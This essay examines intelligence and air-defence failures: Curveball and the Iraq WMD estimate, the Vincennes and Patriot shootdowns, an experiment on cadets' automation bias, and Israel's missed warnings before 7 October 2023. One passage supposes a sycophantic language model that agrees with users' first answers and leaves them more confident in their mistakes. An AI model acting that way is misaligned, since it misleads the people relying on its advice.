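The evidence for the mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany whom the agencies code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him. German intelligence questioned him and refused the Americans direct access. The Pentagon's service did not try to check his story because it saw itself as a mere "conduit" and thought the analysts were responsible for judging credibility. The story was technically plausible, which was all the analysts could judge.

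There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. An American who managed to meet him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, which believed much of his story, reported that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his laboratory trucks supposedly took, but analysts speculated that it was temporary and that the Iraqis had put it up to fool the satellites.

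The dispute over Curveball reached its peak at the CIA in December 2002. An official who dealt with the German intelligence service argued that nobody had vetted him. The analyst on biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed and accurate, and that she had confirmed many of the details on the internet. According to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, the official replied angrily that Curveball had got them from the internet too. An aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, deferred to the analyst as the "master" of the case and, in his summary, played down the doubts.

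The WMD Commission noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. The head of the division that dealt with the Germans said he had warned both McLaughlin and the director, George Tenet, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin did not remember a warning, and Tenet denied that there had been one. Nobody warned Powell, who had spent days removing doubtful claims from his speech. Powell described an accident in a mobile laboratory that had killed twelve Iraqis. Curveball was the main source for this account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. He had claimed to be present at the accident, but travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

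### The tubes and the uranium

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, where the government's nuclear experts worked, thought they were unsuitable. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

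The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The agencies had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001, but Tenet, who ran the CIA and was responsible for coordinating all the agencies, said he had not heard of the disagreement until the estimate was being drafted.

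The estimate included the dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department agreed that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges but still thought Iraq was rebuilding the programme, partly because of reports that it had sought uranium from Niger.

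Those reports came from forged documents. One dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, but CIA analysts did not ask for them until months later, after the State Department had expressed serious doubts about them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. By then Bush had told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

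### How the caveats disappeared

The full estimate included some of the doubts it should have contained, but the CIA left out or weakened them in the unclassified version it released the same month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The secret text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, and the public one began "Iraq has continued". The CIA also cut a sentence in which the agencies acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The public version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own nuclear experts.

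The White House released excerpts of the secret text in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* then marked the words the public version omitted. Paul Pillar, the former CIA official whose account of self-censorship appears earlier, helped write the public version and later said he regretted it.

Politicians went further. In August 2002, before the estimate existed, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. In January 2003, Bush said that "from three Iraqi defectors we know" about the mobile laboratories. The agencies had contributed to Bush's certainty. The WMD Commission found that his daily briefings had overstated the evidence by using dramatic headlines and repeating questionable data.

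Something similar happened in Britain, where the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. In his foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified and had left out warnings about how limited it was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry agreed in 2016 that Blair's certainty was unjustified, and criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that assesses intelligence for the British government, for not correcting him.

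### Did anyone press the analysts?

The Senate committee in 2004 and the Silberman-Robb commission in 2005 both found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments. Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain. These findings deserve some weight, since Senate staff interviewed more than 200 people and the commission's staff hundreds. But they depend largely on analysts saying nobody had influenced them. The Army's study of inflated hamlet ratings in Vietnam had the same weakness. Three Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed with its finding.

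The commissioners' own account contains an awkward exception. The Energy Department's analyst denied any pressure, direct or indirect, but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. A former senior intelligence officer told them that the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". This is very close to what Pillar means by self-censorship, which someone looking only for threats and orders would miss.

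Scholars still disagree about how much such pressure mattered. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argues that it explains little. Foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. So did the State Department's intelligence bureau, even though it dissented on the nuclear question. The administration also pressed hard for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the CIA mostly resisted. Jervis concludes that the analysts drew a plausible inference from Saddam's behaviour, and that better methods would have made them less certain but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

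Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, so he is both a witness and an interested party. In a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, he argued that the administration had decided on war for other reasons and used intelligence to sell the decision, and that analysts knew which reports would please their readers. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) offers a more general explanation. Leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy need to win over doubters at home, and they pressure intelligence agencies for support because the public sees the agencies as independent. Rovner therefore expects estimates to become firmer after leaders commit to a policy.

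The dates only partly support Rovner. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. But the judgement on biological weapons began to harden in 2000 because of Curveball, when Bill Clinton was still president. In 2002, as Rovner would predict, analysts judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, although they also had new satellite images that year.

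Jervis is probably right about why analysts believed in the weapons, but Pillar and Rovner better explain why the analysts did not reconsider. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had named. The IAEA found that Iraq's account of the tubes was consistent with what it saw in the country. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. By then American troops were gathering in the Gulf, and an analyst who changed her mind would have been contradicting the president's case for war.

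### "The intelligence was wrong"

Once the search had failed, leaders could say that they had acted on what the agencies told them. The official inquiries made this easier. The Senate committee postponed examining how politicians had used the intelligence until a second phase, which CNN (2004) reported would not finish before that year's presidential election. Bush's own commission had no authority to examine that question. It wrote to him that what the intelligence professionals had told him "was what they believed. They were simply wrong." RFE/RL (2005) reported that Bush accepted the findings and said the intelligence agencies needed "fundamental change".

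The commission recommended that policymakers push the agencies harder. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that the White House might have caused the problem by pushing too hard, and that nobody could tell without an investigation.

The second phase of the Senate's inquiry ended only in June 2008, with mixed results. Bush's 2002 claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons largely matched the assessments of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*. Claims about a nuclear programme had some support but hid the agencies' disagreements. A few claims had no support. According to the committee's conclusions, as reproduced by the political writer Steve Benen, the available intelligence did not substantiate the claim by the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that Iraq ran weapons facilities too deep underground for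 conventional air strikes to reach. The committee's Democratic chairman, Rockefeller, and nine colleagues backed the report, while five members voted against it (Rockefeller 2008, *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*). The Republican vice-chairman called it "political theatre".

So the defence holds for only some of the claims. It also does not cover the decision to invade. Even if a report of chemical weapons had been correct, Bush and Blair would still have had to decide whether invading was the right response.

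The careers of those involved give little sign that anyone paid for the error:

- **George Tenet** resigned as CIA director in the summer of 2004, and Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December.
- **John Scarlett**, who had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee during the drafting of the British dossier, became head of the foreign intelligence service, MI6, in 2004.
- **George W. Bush** won re-election in November 2004. A year later he said that he was responsible for the decision to go to war, and also for fixing the intelligence agencies.
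- **Tony Blair** accepted responsibility in 2004 for any errors in how his government had presented the intelligence, and won an election the next year.

According to the headline of an April 2005 press report listed by the Carnegie Endowment, CIA analysts who were worried about Curveball had been "forced to leave". If that is accurate, some of the few people who suffered for the mistake had tried to correct it.

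Thompson's problem of many hands fits this outcome better than Elish's crumple zone. The Senate Intelligence Committee held that everyone from the analysts' immediate supervisors up to the CIA's director shared responsibility, and it named no culprit. Leaders could therefore shift the blame without a machine, by placing it on a large organisation that they could promise to reform.

### Three reports or one?

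Much of the error over the mobile laboratories came from counting the same evidence several times. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the laboratories exist, and that each report from an independent source triples the odds. The odds that they exist, rather than not, start at 3 to 7, and one report raises them to 9 to 7, which is a 9 in 16 chance, or 56 per cent.

| Independent reports | Odds | Probability |
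|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| 1 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| 2 | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| 3 | 81 to 7 | 92% |

If all three reports come from one man, the second and third add almost no evidence, because someone who invented the first would have invented the others too. The correct probability is then about 56 per cent, but an analyst who overlooks the shared source will put it at 92 per cent.

The estimate attributed its claim about the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. In July 2002 the CIA cited three defectors, presumably the three whom Bush mentioned in January 2003. In this example, three independent witnesses would justify a 92 per cent probability that the laboratories existed. But the Pentagon's intelligence service had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, and without him the probability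 is 79 per cent. Another took back his story in October 2003, which leaves only Curveball and a probability of 56 per cent. Curveball apparently wanted asylum and would have told the same story whether or not the laboratories existed, so his reports were not evidence, and the probability returns to 30 per cent.

Fairly simple software could have caught the double counting by linking each statement in a draft to its source and showing how many separate people it came from. It could also have blocked the known fabricator's claims. The Pentagon's service never attached its notice about him to his report, so analysts had to remember it, and by July his claims were circulating again. The WMD Commission found in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which papers relied on which source.

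Software could also have listed within seconds every "we judge" and every dissent missing from the public version, and even a calendar function would have flagged the weekday error in the Niger documents. But the officials who prepared the public version already had both texts. A list of lost caveats helps only if somebody has to justify each omission, and the analytic standards that American agencies adopted after Iraq cannot require a president to repeat the caveats in a speech.

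A program that counted sources correctly would still have trusted Curveball and reached 56 per cent when the evidence justified 30. A language model might have done no better than the CIA's analyst, since Curveball's reports were detailed and technically sound. If it had searched the internet for confirmation, it could have found the same pages he may have used.

The shared assumption would have been even harder to remove. An analyst who starts at 80 per cent instead of 30 has odds of 4 to 1, and a single report raises them to 12 to 1, which is again 92 per cent. Asking five models instead of one would not help much if all five had been trained on the same accounts of Iraqi deception in the 1990s. An analyst who uses a formula must at least write down the 80, and a colleague can then dispute it. When a language model drafts a report, no such number is visible.

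Software would not have changed the question either. The estimate covered the "status of and outlook for" Iraq's weapons programmes, and human intelligence collectors had instructions to find out where the weapons were, which presupposed that Iraq had them. Policymakers did not ask what would happen to Iraq after an invasion. Pillar wrote that he received the first such request from the administration about a year into the war.

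## Do officers trust the machine too much? Two air-defence errors and the experiments

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Data in the ship's computers showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew thought it was a fighter diving towards them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet. This time the computers had labelled the aircraft as missiles, and the crews accepted the label.

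The Vincennes's crew appears to have ignored correct computer readings, while the Patriot crews appear to have acted on incorrect ones. It matters which error is more common, because the remedies conflict. A crew that learns to doubt its computer should shoot down fewer friendly jets, but it may also overlook a correct reading and shoot down an airliner.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers, screens and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the tapes to check what the crew told him. His report and his superiors' comments on it make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). They give this sequence:

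1. Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes was close to its route and was fighting Iranian gunboats.
2. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Flight 655 gave a civilian code throughout. But the sailor sending the queries had set his equipment to the distance of the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14 fighter.
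3. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. The pilot was probably busy with air traffic control and not listening to the emergency frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.
4. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending. His own console showed it climbing.
5. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking the console in front of him. Rogers fired two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

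A sailor had also looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to a dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they are sure is happening. Intelligence reports had warned the crew of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and the crew knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. CIA analysts reasoned similarly when they took a failed search for Iraq's mobile laboratories as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden, although the analysts had months to think about it.

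The crew of the Vincennes, not its Aegis system, labelled the civilian airliner an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this was still "a matter for human judgment". The system held the altitude, speed and transponder code, and somebody had to put them together. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry does not support this account.

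The design of the screens made the mistake easier. The large displays Rogers watched could not show altitude, so anyone who wanted it had to read it off a smaller console. The air-defence officer told investigators that the data had meant nothing to him, because he was reacting to people he had worked with and thought reliable. He trusted his colleagues too much, which is hard to describe as aversion to a machine.

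Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report that the plane was diving might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that one more fact would have changed the captain's decision, because an unidentified aircraft was coming straight at him and not answering. If Crowe was right, a better screen would not have saved the airliner. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, instead blamed the Vincennes's aggressiveness, which he wrote had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*.

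The tapes corrected the Pentagon's own story. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing, more slowly, inside the corridor. This is good evidence that machines leave a useful record. The correction came within weeks, whereas researchers needed more than forty years to reconstruct the Vietnam hamlet ratings. But investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they relied on testimony about what was on the captain's screen.

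The officers faced little punishment for the error. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist wrote a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it on Crowe's advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

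Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and Lustig also received a medal. The letter accompanying Rogers's medal praised his "calm direction" of the fight with the gunboats and did not mention the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*.

Elish's crumple zone fits the press coverage better than it fits the Navy's decisions. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors rather than Aegis. But the sailors' superiors then protected them.

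### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending and judged that the batteries had stopped eight and probably the ninth. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

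On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired, and both airmen died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a British board of inquiry found a long chain of causes:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered the many types available worldwide and not just those Iraq was likely to have. A descending Tornado met it.
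- The Tornado's transponder was not answering, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler transponder check.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

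The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that some of the skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied because it had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

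Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias, in which an operator trusts a machine more than it deserves, from cases where procedures tell him to trust it. In those cases, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible for the procedures. The Tornado case is mostly of the second kind, since the British board found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had little else to go on.

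Patriot's rules did not suit the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board thought the system's largely automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the enemy fired only nine missiles. If the software identified all nine missiles and misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false.

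| Sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

A crew told only that the software almost never makes mistakes will not expect this. The crew needs to know how often an alarm is real, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, which is consistent with engagements of two friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles.

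The Board wanted operators to have more control. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted transponder system. The system had already done badly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The military again punished no one. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Navy jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, also died. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than twenty months to release its findings and decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not want the soldiers punished.

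His view of the soldiers is easy to share, but it does not cover the people who set the broad definition or sent the battery to war without its radios. The British summary names none of them. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people, here including those who wrote the software specification.

In both cases a person had to approve the shot. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this requirement gives a false sense of security, because having a person oversee a machine does not mean that person will judge it well. Sometimes the person should not intervene at all. Navy pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they would.

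### From flight simulators to West Point

Inquiries follow disasters, so they reveal little about how often people handle a machine's advice well, whereas experiments can count the successes too. In an influential 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. They did worse at the monitoring than the people without it. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

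More reliable machines may make these errors more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more of them with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A Patriot crew may therefore stop checking a system that keeps hitting real missiles.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined the question in a national security setting. They gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who have learned a little tend to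 overrate themselves.

Their measure of AI background depended mainly on whether people had heard about AI, used it or written programs. Factual knowledge counted for only a fifth of the measure, because the questions turned out to be so hard that just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered them correctly. The result therefore reflects familiarity with AI more than expertise.

For the 2026 study, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. It worked like this:

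1. A participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Five practice rounds followed, with feedback and no time limit.
2. Ten real rounds came next, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five harder ones, something could hide one of the features completely.
3. After the participant's first answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion. The screen described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.
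4. The participant then kept or changed the first answer. Chance decided whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues thought cadets might trust AI more than civilians do, because soldiers must decide fast, or trust it less, because West Point teaches cadets about its limits. Either way, they expected cadets to be less averse to it. They measured both errors using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

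| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows describe the same error with different denominators. Civilians followed wrong advice 143 times, or in 9 per cent of all 1,592 rounds. But the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds, roughly 796, and 143 is about 18 per cent of 796. The third row comes from a regression that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

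The third row is more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often an officer will go along with the machine when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in twelve, and civilians nearly one time in five. Given the sample size, the cadets' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent.

### How far to believe the results

Kahn and colleagues' 45 per cent figure does not support the conclusion they draw from it, that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, because the table seems to include rounds in which the AI simply agreed with the participant. Multiplying 236 cadets by five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, gives 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table.

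A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", heard the AI say "friendly" and kept his answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score about 50 per cent, and both groups scored close to that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. It probably can't separate distrust from agreement either. That leaves the comparison of wrong advice as the solid result, though it also has problems.

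Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the civilians' apparent gullibility may be a sensible response to not knowing. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Cadets also changed their answers only about half as often as civilians, across all kinds of advice. Someone who never changes an answer can't show automation bias on this test, however poor their judgement. Stubbornness might therefore explain part of the cadets' success.

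Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives the idea little support, since among people in the same group, those who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. Cadets might differ from civilians for many other reasons, including who applies to a military academy and how seriously they take a test of aircraft recognition. The cadets were all at an American academy and mostly men, while the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women.

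The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters, since recognising a wing shape does not depend on technology. That is true, but people's willingness to trust the advice may have changed in between. By 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make things up, which may have made them warier, or had come to rely on one, which may have made them more trusting.

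The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so nobody could miss a danger because the machine had not warned them. Such failures may be the more serious form of automation bias for intelligence, because an unexpected attack is by definition one that people did not act on in time.

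### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

If leaders are to use a computer's advice as an excuse, that advice should carry more weight than a human's. The West Point experiment found little sign of this. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds when the advice came from an AI and 6.1 per cent when it came from a human analyst. For civilians the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. This experiment measured whether people follow advice; other experiments have studied how they assign blame afterwards.

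Cadets responded much more than civilians to the claim that an adviser had undergone extensive testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The claim was worthless in the experiment, because chance decided whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-judged trust, which it might be in a well-run army, but here the cadets were trusting an assurance they could not check, much as the Patriot crews did when the Army told them to trust the system.

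People's opinions of AI are a poor predictor of how they use it. Civilians leaned towards thinking that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while cadets leaned slightly towards thinking it is not. But within the two groups, people with a higher opinion of AI were not significantly more likely to follow its wrong advice.

Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) gets closer to decisions about war. Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judge invented options whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can work out which features sway them. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work, together with an earlier study of cadets, as showing that military people trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The method suits his subject because researchers can't randomly vary conditions in a real war room.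 But it records what officers say they would trust, and the West Point results suggest that this may not predict what they do when the answer on the screen is wrong and they have seconds to decide.

The adviser in these experiments said only "friendly" or "enemy", whereas a language model gives reasons. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that explanations, which ought to help people catch mistakes, can instead increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

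The experimental adviser's advice also did not depend on the participant's first answer, whereas a sycophantic model would tend to agree with it. Such a model would produce almost no automation bias on the West Point test, because participants would have little reason to change an answer it had just confirmed. They would keep their original mistakes and become more confident in them.

### From aircraft to intentions

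Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Reassuring results do not always carry over either. Software that names an aircraft and software that estimates whether a government will attack may both count as decision support, but people can check an aircraft's identity in ways they can't check a forecast of a government's actions.

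In the easier rounds, participants had a guide to three features and a picture to compare it with. Nobody has a guide like that to a foreign leader's plans. Estimating intentions is more like the harder rounds, in which a feature was missing and participants could not work out the answer, however careful they were. Kahn and colleagues had to leave those rounds out when they measured bias, because participants could not tell good advice from bad. The experiment therefore did not measure bias under the conditions in which a president usually reads an assessment.

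The Vincennes inquiry faced the same difficulty. Fogarty wanted Washington to tell Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Crist rejected the message because the government was already pursuing the matter through the international civil aviation body, but Fogarty's point is still valid. Fogarty also thought that a captain could not disregard an aircraft merely because it sent a civilian code and flew a civilian route, since it might be on a suicide mission. If Aegis had been able to display "Airbus", Rogers would have had a strong reason not to fire, but he would still have been inferring what the pilot meant to do. Even a real F-14 might only have been on patrol. The KGB's computer model could not establish intentions either.

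Some lessons from the air-defence cases also apply to intelligence analysis. An unchecked claim about enemy intentions can travel up an intelligence service, as Curveball's claims did, just as the false report of a dive reached the captain of the Vincennes. The West Point participants worked alone, so the experiment could not detect errors of this kind. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams in future.

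A cabinet's extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for contrary evidence. Few people did so in the five months between the US intelligence estimate on Iraq in October 2002 and the invasion.

A closer test would give officers or analysts disguised files from a past crisis, along with a machine assessment that is sometimes wrong. They would estimate the probability of an attack before and after reading the assessment, and researchers would score both estimates against what happened. Repeated over many crises, the test would show whether the machine improved people's judgement or only their confidence. But researchers could use only crises whose outcome is known, which would leave out many pre-emptive strikes.

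## Israel: the missed attack of 7 October 2023 and machine-made target lists

On 7 October 2023 thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israeli intelligence had held a detailed version of their plan for more than a year. The Israeli army then bombed Gaza, finding many of its targets with software that rated people and buildings much faster than analysts could.

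Unit 8200, the army's electronic surveillance unit, had a part in both the missed attack and the target lists. Its commanders had invested heavily in AI before the attack, and some former officers blame that investment for the failure to foresee it. During the bombing that followed, critics accused the army of letting machines choose whom to kill. In each case, the machine might have created the error or passed on one that people had made, or people might have used it as an excuse for their own error.

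### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Israeli leaders thought that Hamas did not want a large war and could not start one. They assumed it would not risk the money Gaza earned from labourers working in Israel and from Gulf states' investment. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) calls this belief the *conceptzia*, or "concept", a word that goes back to Israel's failure in 1973. Military intelligence was then sure that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force, and it explained away signs that an attack was coming.

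The belief was also convenient. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's cabinet included advocates of the West Bank settlements who could bring down his government. The army reassigned troops and intelligence staff from Gaza to focus on the West Bank, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, so an analyst who predicted an invasion from Gaza was also telling her superiors that their priorities were wrong.

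Pillar's account of self-censorship does not describe this case well, because several junior people wrote exactly what they thought. Their superiors did the filtering.

### The plan called Jericho Wall

An early version of Hamas's invasion plan reached Israeli intelligence in 2018. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, did not consider it a realistic threat, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a fuller version of about 40 pages and code-named it Jericho Wall. The plan called for Hamas to attack on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday (7 October 2023 was both), knock out cameras and communications with drones, and then overrun army bases and villages.

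Officers did discuss the plan. In July 2022 a briefing from the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, called such an invasion the gravest threat its forces faced. That month Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nobody acted on the order, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. By November, a document of about 60 pages from the army's Southern Command devoted only one page to an above-ground assault. It used the word "raid", not "invasion", according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. The warning had become milder as it moved up the hierarchy, as had criticism of Curveball, the source behind Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories.

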